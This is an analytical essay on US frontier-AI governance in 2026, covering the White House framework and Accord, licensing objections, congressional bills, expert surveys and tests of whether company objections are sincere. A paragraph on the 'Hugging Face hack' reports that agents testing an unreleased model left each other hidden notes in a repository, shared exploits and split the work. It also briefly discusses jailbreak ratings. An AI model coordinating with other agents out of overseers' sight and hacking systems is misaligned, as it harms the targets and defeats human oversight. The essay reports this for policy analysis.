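On 4 August, the administration presented its voluntary framework to the leading companies at the White House and declined to publish it. Nolan (2026) pieced together some of the contents in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The framework reportedly covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said it defines neither term clearly. Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and several groups of officials review it. The framework appears not to cover open-weight models.

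The administration took a much lighter approach on 29 September, when the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
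- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them;
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees the rest.

The Accord creates no legal duties, although it says laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In October, the task force responsible for the Accord began work and told companies to report incidents.

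The companies had no deadlines until 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. It must adopt minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and it "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date. The auditor may therefore start a month before there are standards to audit against. Each company writes its own standards, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing.

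### Which objections to licensing came true

Opponents of licensing had warned of vague standards, political discretion and long delays. The table compares these and two other warnings with what happened in 2026.

| Objection | What happened | Would a licensing law avoid the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials have no clear pass mark | The government gave Anthropic no details at first, and the August framework reportedly leaves key terms undefined | Partly. Congress can require a published standard, but experts have not agreed on one |
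| Officials can favour or punish companies | Officials acted without published criteria or an appeal process; nobody has proved a political motive | Mostly, if the law limits the grounds for refusal and lets courts review decisions quickly |
| Reviews take too long | Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 was limited for 13 | No. Formal procedures could take longer |
| Rules protect established companies | Large companies attended the briefings; smaller ones could not read the framework | Partly. Publication and exemptions would help |
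| Foreign models fill the gap | Chinese open-weight models approached the abilities of the restricted ones | No |

The most damaging problem was the lack of a set standard for approval. Anthropic conceded that developers had no common way to rate a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a scale with four criteria: how much ability the technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things.

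A scale like this would give officials and companies something definite to argue about. But the companies drafting it have models to sell, and Congress or a regulator would still have to decide what score would justify taking a model off the market.

The delays were far shorter than the 18 to 24 months that Microsoft's president had quoted for a federal wetlands permit, partly because senior people gave the reviews unusual attention. Altman dealt directly with the commerce and treasury secretaries, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. An agency that reviewed dozens of models a year could not rely on such attention.

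Even a short delay can be expensive. If a tenth of Anthropic's $65 billion in yearly revenue depended on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 19 days offline would cost about $340 million. That is more than twice the $150 million per model at which the licence in the earlier example did more harm than good. Society would lose less than Anthropic, because many customers could switch to another model. A leading model could also do more harm than an average one, so the delay may still have been justified.

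It is hard to tell what the public gained in return. Anthropic's new filter blocks one technique, which Anthropic says was never dangerous. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not describe any. If the government had to publish a summary of each review, outsiders could judge whether the changes were worth the wait.

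People suspected a political motive because Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic argued that the label was retaliation for refusing to relax limits on military uses of its models, and in March a judge temporarily blocked parts of the designation. OpenAI also had to wait when GPT-5.6 was held, which makes it less likely that hostility to Anthropic explains everything. But OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's, and it kept some customers while Anthropic lost them all.

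The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that nobody outside the government can check. It argues that secret rules could let officials give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. Critics on the right made similar complaints. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the arrangement an informal licensing system without consistent rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than the Biden administration's rules.

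The faults these critics describe come from improvisation. Under its own terms, the June order gives nobody rights they can enforce in court, but a licensing law could. Using export controls caused further trouble, because a rule based on nationality cut off every foreign user at once. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that allied governments had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. A law written for AI could let officials restrict one dangerous use of a model without cutting off trusted users.

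An opponent of licensing can reply that a statute would not make officials wiser, and that courts often defer to the government on national security. These are reasons to write the statute's limits carefully, but not to do without a statute, since the administration was able to stop two models without one.

Open-weight models are a problem for any American licence. Asokan (2026), in *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, cites a report that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos. If attackers can download an equally capable model, holding back an American one mainly delays defenders. A hold is more useful when a model is clearly ahead of the rest, because defenders then have time to fix vulnerabilities before other models catch up.

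### Whether release is the right checkpoint

Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, doubts that governments should concentrate on release. She told Axios that companies have strong commercial reasons to launch quickly, so any test or approval required before release will come under pressure and could easily be rushed. A model can also do harm before release if someone inside the company misuses it or an adversary steals it. She wants evaluators to assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the company plans to sell them. She also wants outside audits and legal liability, so that companies have to show they are not taking unreasonable risks.

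The Hugging Face hack, which became public weeks later, supports her argument. According to Nolan, OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents involved in testing an unreleased model began leaving each other notes in an internal software repository. The agents later shared partial exploits and divided up the work. Officials were deciding which customers could use GPT-5.6 while a more immediate danger was developing inside the company. A check at release would have come too late to prevent it. A quarterly review might have caught it, but only if the evaluators had looked at the agents' records as well as the model's test scores.

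The August framework moves further in the wrong direction, since officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. One useful measure reportedly requires a company to limit its own employees' access to a model while the government reviews it. But that restriction lasts at most 30 days and begins only when the company chooses to submit the model, which may be after months of internal use.

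Regular reviews also have a gap, because a model can be released between them. If a company finishes a model the day after a quarterly review and releases it two weeks later, the public could use it for more than ten weeks before an evaluator saw it. The company could still add safeguards to a closed model or withdraw it, but it would be too late to do either with an open-weight model. A law could combine quarterly reviews with a check before release that applied only to open-weight models and to models much more capable than any the evaluators had examined. Most releases would then go ahead without a wait, and evaluators would have less reason to rush.

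### Disclosure, court review and the bills in Congress

The simplest proposal was to publish the framework's existing rules. A coalition of advocates asked Trump to do this in a letter dated 9 September and released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Smaller developers could then find out whether the rules covered them, although the government could reasonably keep some test questions secret.

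The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict dangerous models. The government would have to disclose each restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. The first two safeguards would correct much of what went wrong in June. The override would be weaker than it sounds, because the president could veto it, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers. Having each restriction expire unless Congress renewed it would limit the president's power more.

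By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would move decisions about models out of the national security agencies. She told Fortune that these decisions belong in a civilian agency, where people can see and question them. But her revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. A regulator with the power to block a model but no standard to apply could repeat the main mistake of June, even if it made its decisions in public.

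Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the licences OpenAI requested in 2023, because it would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Toner considers this the least suitable stage for a check. The regulator would also need a standard for passing models and enough staff to avoid long queues.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could observe models that the public never sees, which is close to what Toner recommends. The government could also require limits on how fast models' abilities grow. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. They would be liable if an agent hacked a company without being told to, but apparently not if a user deliberately attacked hospitals, as in the earlier example. Most of the measures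 would start 18 months after the bill passed, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028.

All three bills go further than OpenAI's June blueprint, which gave nobody the power to block a release and asked Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks. The MONITOR Act would also create the kind of prior approval that Altman told the Senate in 2025 would be "disastrous". OpenAI has said since September that it is willing to support bills it would have designed differently, and these three, especially the MONITOR Act, would test that willingness.

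Anthropic's June framework already accepts a power to block models, so Anthropic should find that part of the FRONTIER Act easier to support. But Anthropic wants federal law to set requirements for developers, and would let it replace state laws that are no stronger. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement goes beyond the framework, though not far beyond Amodei's comparison with aircraft regulation. Of the leading executives' proposals, Hassabis's compulsory stage is closest to the MONITOR Act, but he would give the decision to an industry-funded body instead of a government department.

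None of the three proposals had become law by 4 December. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

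## Disagreement among independent researchers and scholars

The bills before Congress differ over when officials should step in, and researchers outside the companies are just as divided. Their views help in judging the companies' objections. If a law professor with nothing to gain also thinks that early rules would write the wrong tests into law, nobody can dismiss the argument as self-serving when a developer makes it. The developer may still repeat the professor's objection and leave out the remedy.

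In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, reviewed a January essay in which Dario Amodei asked governments to intervene "as surgically as possible". Frazier pointed out Amodei's financial stake but shared the worry that legislators easily make rules about the wrong things when a technology changes fast. He also wanted *sunset clauses*, which make a law expire unless the legislature renews it, and a duty to collect data on whether the law works. A company that cites Frazier's worry to oppose a bill, but asks for neither of these measures, has adopted only part of his position.

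### Good practice

Experts agree most about what a careful developer should do. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 specialists to rate 50 statements about developers' conduct, and 51 replied. About half worked for AI companies. Ninety-eight per cent agreed that developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous abilities, commission outside audits, restrict unsafe uses and pay people to attack their models in search of weaknesses. On average, 85 per cent agreed with each practice.

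Telling the government about a powerful model before release was among the least popular of the 50 practices in the survey. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), it averaged 0.9, compared with 1.9 for assessing risks. Academics gave it 1.5, people from civil society 1.0 and company staff only 0.5, even though company staff supported the 50 practices as a whole more than any other group did. The groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant, but it fits the companies' later objections, which were mostly to official powers and seldom to the precautions themselves. The survey closed on 8 May 2023, eight days before Sam Altman called for AI licensing at a Senate hearing.

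Schuett and colleagues suspect that the general wording of their survey raised agreement. Respondents can easily favour an audit when the question doesn't specify who chooses the auditor or what happens if the model fails. In 2024, 76 specialists in fields from AI safety to critical infrastructure assessed 27 measures against the systemic risks of general-purpose models, and also judged a broad range effective and technically feasible. Surveys like these help companies decide which measures to adopt, but give legislators little help in choosing between regulatory instruments.

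### Legal duties

Researchers agree much less about what the law should require. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts answers questions over several rounds. In January and February 2025, 24 American experts judged 11 kinds of law and policy. They were unsure whether most of these were desirable or feasible, and became more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. They found voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising.

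The panel judged both whether a measure would be good and whether it could happen, and companies influence the second by lobbying. This limits how far a developer that opposes compulsory audits can rely on the result. The panel may also have been too pessimistic about the states, since Illinois made yearly audits compulsory 17 months later with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The legal safe harbours that Romanosky and colleagues recommend would protect researchers, and are quite different from the liability shield OpenAI supported in Illinois.

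A much larger panel was more favourable to binding rules. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts, only nine of whom said they worked for a frontier company. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic outcomes if present trends continue, counting financial and intangible harm as well as deaths. They concluded that voluntary action by developers needs rules and enforcement behind it. The study ranked risks, so it cannot show whether these experts would prefer licensing, audits or lawsuits.

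The most recent survey shows how quickly people who support "some rule" disagree over which one. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, asked American security practitioners about AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* explains that the survey opened on 30 April, soon after Claude Mythos Preview appeared, and closed just before the Hugging Face hack. At least 74 per cent thought testing models was an effective way to reduce catastrophic risk, while international coordination came last.

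Forty-two of them, mostly cybersecurity experts, also answered a question about regulating AI's cyber risks, and 39 wanted some standard. Of those, about 15 preferred federal minimum rules combined with rules for each sector, 13 preferred sector rules alone, and 11 preferred mandatory federal rules across all sectors. Sector rules are close to what IBM asked Congress for in 2023, so some people who do not sell AI supported a similar approach. But the order could have changed if three people had answered differently, and the question did not separate duties on developers from duties on the hospitals and power companies that criminals attack.

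For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) questioned 29 European experts in mid-2024, including policymakers and researchers but hardly anyone from industry. The panel concluded that whether AI regulation lasts will probably depend more on enforcement than on its technical details or scope. If the panel is right, the staffing of Europe's AI Office matters more than whether the compute threshold is 10^25 or 10^26.

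### The main positions

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, would give governments the strongest powers. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in 2024, they and other researchers wrote that governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable models and halt it if worrying abilities appear. Developers would have to show that their plans kept the risk acceptable. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI, who told Axios in June 2026 that "regulation should never come from industry," also wants the government in charge, despite doubts about its present capabilities.

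Gabriel Weil would put liability first, strengthened by punitive damages and compulsory insurance. Helen Toner favours disclosure and outside audits, backed by liability. She told Axios that neither industry nor government should have full control, and called the laws of California, New York and Illinois a good first step. She also wants "a technically capable government agency that can engage deeply with companies". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now promotes independent auditing, is also interested in what happens inside companies. An auditor who examines only a finished model will not see weak security, risky internal use or a safety team that managers overrule. Auditors also need supervision.

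Dean Ball (2025) proposed that private bodies authorised and overseen by the government certify frontier developers who chose to take part. In return, those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. In the hospital example, the hospitals would have a much weaker claim against a certified developer, or none. The liability shield OpenAI supported in Illinois a year later was similar but did not require certification.

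Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think governments should focus on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from attacks, instead of trying to control who has powerful models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through society gradually, like earlier general-purpose technologies, and that tight control would concentrate power and be hard to enforce. They still favour transparency and incident reporting, because better evidence helps defenders. In the hospital example, they would look first at the networks, where a $100,000 security update might have stopped the attack.

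Some of the security practitioners' answers support the case for resilience. Several told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that AI mostly exploits weaknesses that organisations already have, and one thought the targets at highest risk were "under-resourced operators of essential services". Resilience also protects against models that American law cannot reach. Adam Gleave of the research firm FAR.AI told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". But poor hospitals and water companies would need money to improve their defences, and people cannot be protected against a new virus as quickly as software can be patched.

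### Where the disagreement comes from

Each position depends on assumptions that its opponents doubt.

| Position | Works well if | Works badly if |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Tests reveal dangers, and officials judge fairly | Models pass tests they should fail, or officials abuse their power |
| Liability first | Small accidents come before large ones, and victims can prove their case | The first serious accident exceeds what the company can pay |
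| Disclosure and outside audits | Auditors are independent, and somebody acts on their findings | Developers choose lenient auditors, or nobody has power to act |
| Certification in return for protection | Certifiers compete on quality | Certifiers compete on leniency |
| Resilience | Defenders can prepare in time | An attack spreads faster than any defence |

How suddenly a catastrophe might come matters as much as how likely it is. Suppose two researchers agree that there is a 5 per cent chance of a $400 billion catastrophe in the next ten years, an expected loss of $20 billion. A rule adopted now would halve the chance, reducing the expected loss by $10 billion, but would cost $4 billion because nobody yet knows which precautions work. Its net value would be $6 billion. If legislators waited, they would write a better rule that cost only $1 billion, but they would adopt it in time only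 if a smaller accident came first.

Two researchers who agree about the size of the risk can still disagree about the law if they differ on the chance of such a warning. One who puts the chance at 85 per cent values waiting at $7.5 billion (85 per cent of $10 billion, minus the $1 billion cost) and would wait, while one who puts it at 30 per cent values waiting at $2 billion and would act now.

A warning also helps only if legislators respond to it. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that more than 70 per cent of the foreign policy experts they surveyed considered a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. The Hugging Face hack was a warning of this kind, but by early December 2026 no federal law had followed. If only half of all warnings led to a law in time, waiting would be worth just $3.25 billion even to the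 more optimistic researcher, who should then act now.

Frazier's sunset clauses bear on another cause of disagreement, whether legislators can correct early rules. The harms of a technology are hard to foresee until it is widely used, and by then the technology is hard to control, a problem for officials that Ojanen and colleagues call the Collingridge dilemma. If a sunset clause led legislators to repair the early rule soon enough to reduce its cost from $4 billion to $2 billion, acting now would be worth $8 billion, and both researchers would prefer to act now even if every warning led to a law. But a sunset clause also lets opponents end a useful law simply by blocking its renewal.

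People also disagree about how far to trust tests. The security practitioners rated testing highly, but according to the foreword to their survey, they could not agree on whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. Someone who trusts tests can support a decision made when a model is released, while someone who doesn't has reason to prefer inspectors inside the company, who can see how a model behaves in ordinary work, or resilience, which does not require predicting which model is dangerous.

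They also disagree about how far to trust the state. Only 5 per cent of the experts in Brandt and Segal's survey expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI, and respondents' main concerns included regulatory capture. People who share this pessimism may still prefer different instruments. Those who expect companies to capture an agency may prefer courts, which hear from victims as well as developers, while those who fear political abuse may prefer private certifiers, although companies could capture certifiers too.

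### Two co-authors and one safeguard

Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, agree about the danger but have differed over developers' liability. They based their joint proposal to regulate companies instead of models on a shared account of the threats. Yet Ball had proposed limiting developers' liability for misuse, while Ramakrishnan and two colleagues had earlier argued in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, that the prospect of damages can push AI companies towards safer practices. He and his colleagues presented lawsuits as one mechanism among several, partly because a federal regulatory system might not come soon.

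The choice between their approaches depends largely on whether a specialist body beforehand or a court afterwards is better at judging care. In the hospital example, safeguards costing $5 million prevent $15 million in expected damage. If the certifier requires them, the developer installs them with or without legal protection. If the certifier overlooks them, a developer protected from lawsuits saves $5 million by leaving them out, whereas one that victims can sue still has reason to install them. Each such omission costs society a net $10 million. However, Ball's scheme would spare careful developers from juries that mistake bad luck for carelessness, and the protection might attract companies that would not otherwise volunteer for certification.

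Cristian Trout, who shares Ball's interest in market-based solutions, would use insurers. In a footnote to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, he writes that the alternatives seem to needlessly recreate what already exists, since insurance is a mature industry that governments already know how to regulate. An insurer also loses money when it misjudges a developer, while a certifier may lose only some of its reputation.

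### Ties to companies, funders and each other

Few of these people are wholly independent. Ball joined OpenAI on 6 July 2026 to lead a policy team called Strategic Futures. According to Dina's *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (2026), he reports to Jason Kwon, who wrote OpenAI's letter opposing SB 1047. Ball described the job as a chance to shape a new kind of institution, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). He had published his certification proposal more than a year before he joined, so his salary from OpenAI cannot explain it, though companies may prefer to hire people whose views already suit them.

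Ball's later work calls for more caution. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) launched his team's blog on OpenAI's website with a notice that posts express their authors' views and not the company's, but readers still cannot know which arguments an employee has decided not to publish.

Former insiders can be biased in either direction. Toner was one of the OpenAI directors who voted to remove Altman in 2023, which might make her harsher on the company or better informed about it. Funders also have preferences. The Future of Life Institute drafted the model bill on strict liability and paid for the security practitioners' survey, although the Institute for Security and Technology says its supporters do not determine its conclusions. Trout works for an AI insurance company and had research support from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

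The 2023 survey also came from researchers at that centre, including Markus Anderljung. He helped write the paper that recommends starting with general principles, the study of British AI policy, and the article with Ramakrishnan on lawsuits. He was also a vice-chair for Europe's Code of Practice and gave Trout early guidance. When these works agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same conclusion from researchers who had never worked together. This doesn't make his arguments wrong, and a small field will always have prominent members.

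## How to tell a design critique from opposition to any regulation

Independent researchers can show that an objection is reasonable, but not that the company raising it would accept a better rule. Political scientists who study American business and the welfare state have the same difficulty. They disagree over whether companies that backed new social programmes wanted them or only feared that the alternative would be worse.

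### What business wanted from Social Security and Medicare

In the 1930s, a small minority of employers supported the Social Security Act, which created public pensions and unemployment insurance. Many did so only because they feared the alternative would be worse. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, call this the problem of preferences, meaning that a company's stated position reflects what it thinks it can get as well as what it wants. They also warn against inferring employers' original views from their later ones, because employers who accept a law years afterwards may have adapted to it or given up hope of repealing it.

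Broockman (2012), in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, found a similar pattern in the history of Medicare, public health insurance for older people. Until the autumn of 1964, the National Association of Manufacturers told Congress that no such programme was necessary. The Democrats then won a landslide, which made some version of Medicare almost certain to pass. The association began urging its members to back a voluntary insurance plan from the Republican congressman John Byrnes. In February 1965, one of its staff wrote to Byrnes praising five features of his plan. Broockman points out that all five were advantages over the government's bill, not over having no programme.

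An AI developer that says it prefers one bill to another has not said whether it prefers either to no bill. Broockman suggests comparing what people say as political conditions change, and what they say to different audiences. For example, Wilbur Mills, the committee chairman who steered Medicare through the House, discussed it readily with older constituents but avoided the subject in front of chambers of commerce. A company may also hide its support, pretending to oppose a bill it would accept in order to win further concessions.

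Korpi (2006), in *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States*, separates *protagonists*, who propose a reform, from *consenters*, who accept it later, and *antagonists*, who oppose it to the end. Korpi looks at who moved first, because someone can consent to a reform without having wanted it. On SB 1047, Anthropic was close to a consenter and OpenAI was an antagonist. Both became protagonists when they proposed federal laws in June 2026. But Broockman shows that opponents also initiated several health programmes, to head off larger ones. A company might draft a federal bill for the same reason.

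Swenson's *Misrepresented Interests* (2018) disputes this account of Medicare. He argues that many large companies genuinely supported moderate reform, and that the official positions of business associations are poor evidence of what their members thought. He also denies that the letter to Byrnes stated the association's official position. His criticism is a useful warning to sceptics of AI companies too, because if they treat every statement in favour of regulation as hidden opposition, no statement could prove them wrong.

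One way out is to look at what a statement costs. A 2023 study of AI by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, defines *costly signals* as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it fails to follow through. Helen Toner, who then sat on OpenAI's board, was one of the study's authors. It describes four kinds of cost:

- A company *ties its hands* with a public promise that it would be embarrassed to break.
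- It bears *sunk costs* when it pays at the outset, for instance for a testing facility.
- It bears *instalment costs* when it accepts a continuing burden, such as regular verification.
- It bears *reducible costs* when it pays at the outset but can recover the money later, as with research into models that are easier to interpret.

A company risks almost nothing by calling for sensible regulation or endorsing a bill that is sure to pass. It can risk much more by asking for a rule that legislators were not otherwise considering, because they might adopt it.

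### Eight tests

In the table, a sincere objector is one who would accept another binding rule with the same aim. A strategic objector wants as little binding regulation as possible.

| Test | What a sincere objector does | What a strategic objector does | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objection fits the text | Names a clause and describes it accurately | Attacks duties the bill does not contain, or names no clause | A good lawyer can find a real flaw in any bill |
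| The company offers an alternative of comparable force | Proposes another binding rule that would prevent about as much harm | Proposes a much weaker rule or voluntary commitments | A strong proposal costs little if it has no chance of passing |
| Opposition ends when legislators meet the objection | Supports the amended bill, or stops opposing it | Finds a new objection | The company may give in only because the bill will pass anyway |
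| The company states its conditions beforehand and honours them | Names an amendment, event or date, and keeps its word | Says that the time is not right | The condition may be one that will never be met |
| Its positions match across years, places, trade associations and political spending | Takes much the same line everywhere, or explains the change | Supports rules in public while its associations or money work against them | Honest people change their minds, and a company that opposes every rule is also consistent |
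| It already does voluntarily what it opposes as a mandate | Follows the practice and objects to compulsion or detail | Avoids the practice | The practice may be cheap, and the company can stop |
| Disinterested experts agree | Adopts the experts' remedy as well as their criticism | Repeats the criticism and leaves out the remedy | Experts disagree, and some share funders or employers |
| The position does not burden rivals most | Accepts costs for itself | Favours duties that its rivals would find hardest to meet | A good rule may happen to favour careful companies |

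Comparing a company's positions over time shows the most about its motives when the danger and the political pressure to regulate move in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2025, models became more capable while the Senate lost interest in restricting them. A company that cared mainly about the danger should have asked for stricter rules in 2025 than in 2023, and one that followed the politics should have asked for weaker ones. By September 2026, capabilities and political pressure were both rising, so new support for regulation fits either motive.

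Trade associations let a company oppose a bill without signing the letter itself. Google and Meta, for example, belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which has criticised AI rules in three states. Swenson's caution applies here, because an association may speak only for its most determined members. But a company that disagrees can say so publicly, so its silence is weak evidence that it agrees.

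Political donations cost more than letters. In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped finance Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI welcomed the act after the governor signed it. Brockman gave the money personally, so it is weaker evidence of the company's position than a corporate donation would be. Meta set up its own political funds that year to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards. Anthropic's donation is a sunk cost in CSET's sense, although a company can also spend money to get rules that suit it.

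Safety ratings help with the test of voluntary practice. For its *AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked each company 34 questions, and a panel of independent experts considered the answers when rating the company's safety efforts. Anthropic reported that outsiders had tested its best model before release. It also indicated that it had an unpublished whistleblowing policy, a year after asking California to narrow whistleblower protections. Companies report on themselves in the survey and may skip questions. The institute also campaigns for strict AI laws, so its choice of questions is not neutral. A high rating would show that a company follows a practice, but not that it would accept a legal duty to follow it.

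The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts how, in April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview but gave only selected partners access to the model, so that defenders could prepare before other developers had similar models. Anthropic gave up sales, though it also gained publicity. The decision is good evidence that the company believed its own warnings about hacking, but weaker evidence about whether it wanted officials to be able to make such decisions.

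### How much a pass is worth

Suppose 100 companies object sincerely and 100 object strategically, and that 80 per cent of the sincere objectors and 40 per cent of the strategic ones pass a given test. A company that passes then has a 67 per cent chance of being sincere, because 80 of the 120 that pass are. With three independent tests that have the same pass rates, about 51 sincere and 6 strategic objectors pass all three, and the chance rises to 89 per cent.

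With these numbers, a failure moves the odds more than a pass does. A company that fails a single test has a 25 per cent chance of being sincere, and a failure after three passes lowers the chance from 89 per cent to 73. Someone who begins by thinking that only one objector in five is sincere would reach 67 per cent, rather than 89, after three independent passes.

The tests are not independent, however. The same policy team writes the accurate criticism, drafts the alternative and finds the professor who agrees, so a company that passes one test will probably pass the others. Suppose that half of strategic objectors have teams good enough to pass each test as often as sincere objectors do, while the other half always fail. Overall, 40 per cent of strategic objectors still pass each test. One pass still raises the chance of sincerity to 67 per cent, but a second and third add nothing, because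 the first test has already ruled out the strategic objectors who always fail, and the rest pass as often as sincere ones.

Even an opponent of any regulation has good reasons to propose amendments. They weaken the bill if legislators accept them and let the opponent say it tried to help if legislators refuse, and the opponent gains a place in the negotiations either way. The American Medical Association firmly opposed Medicare, yet it drafted a rival plan and spent nearly $1 million advertising it. A list of amendments is therefore weak evidence that a company objects only to a bill's design, until legislators adopt some of them and the company has to respond.

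A test is stronger evidence of sincerity when passing it requires a sacrifice. If 60 per cent of sincere objectors but only 10 per cent of strategic ones would make that sacrifice, a single pass raises the probability that an objector is sincere from 50 to 86 per cent, nearly as much as passing three easy, independent tests. Stating a condition in advance and honouring it is a test of this kind, because the company may have to support a law it dislikes. So is asking for a strict rule when nobody is threatening to impose one.

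Legislators can also make an insincere offer backfire by accepting it. In March 1965, Mills combined the government's hospital insurance with Byrnes's plan and a version of the medical association's. According to Broockman, this stunned Byrnes, and the result was far larger than the bill he had been trying to limit. If a developer recommends liability or audits instead of a stricter rule, a legislature could write the recommendation into the bill alongside that rule and see whether the developer still supports it.

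### Five cases

The table applies the tests to five positions. Simply adding up the entries would be misleading, because the tests overlap and some are more informative than others.

| Test | Anthropic on pre-harm enforcement | OpenAI on licences | OpenAI on state laws | OpenAI on liability | Meta on the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the text | Mostly | No text to check | Fail in 2024 | Fail | Partly |
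| Comparable alternative | Partly | Fail in 2025, partly in 2026 | Fail in 2024, partly in 2026 | Fail | Fail |
| Opposition ends when met | Pass | Untested | Untested | Unclear | Untested |
| Conditions stated and honoured | Pass | Fail | Fail in 2024, partly in 2026 | Fail | Fail |
| Positions match | Partly | Fail | Fail | Fail | Consistent, but in opposition |
| Already does it | Fail since February 2026 | Pass | Pass | Hard to apply | Partly |
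| Disinterested experts agree | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mostly fail | Partly |
| Does not burden rivals most | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| **Verdict** | Probably a design critique | Not one in 2025, possibly one since | Opposition to any state law in 2024, much softer since | An attempt to limit accountability, later abandoned in part | Closest to opposition to any binding rule |

All five positions pass the test about rivals because each would have lightened competitors' duties too, so the test does not help distinguish them. Suspicions of regulatory capture are more relevant to the rules companies propose than to those they oppose.

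In July 2024, Anthropic told California which changes it wanted to SB 1047. After the legislature made about half of them, the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic was comparing the bill with no bill, a comparison missing from the letter to Byrnes. In August 2024, it also predicted that stricter rules might make sense in two to three years. Within 22 months, it had backed an Illinois bill that allowed fines before any harm occurred and proposed letting a federal agency seek court orders against dangerous models. Few people in Washington were considering such a power, so it is hard to explain the proposal as an attempt to avoid worse regulation.

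The alternative it offered in 2024 was weaker, because liability deters too little when a company could not pay for the damage from a disaster. Its positions have also varied. It opposed a 72-hour reporting deadline in California but welcomed a New York law that contained one, and it endorsed SB 53 even though the bill lacked the liability it had called for a year earlier.

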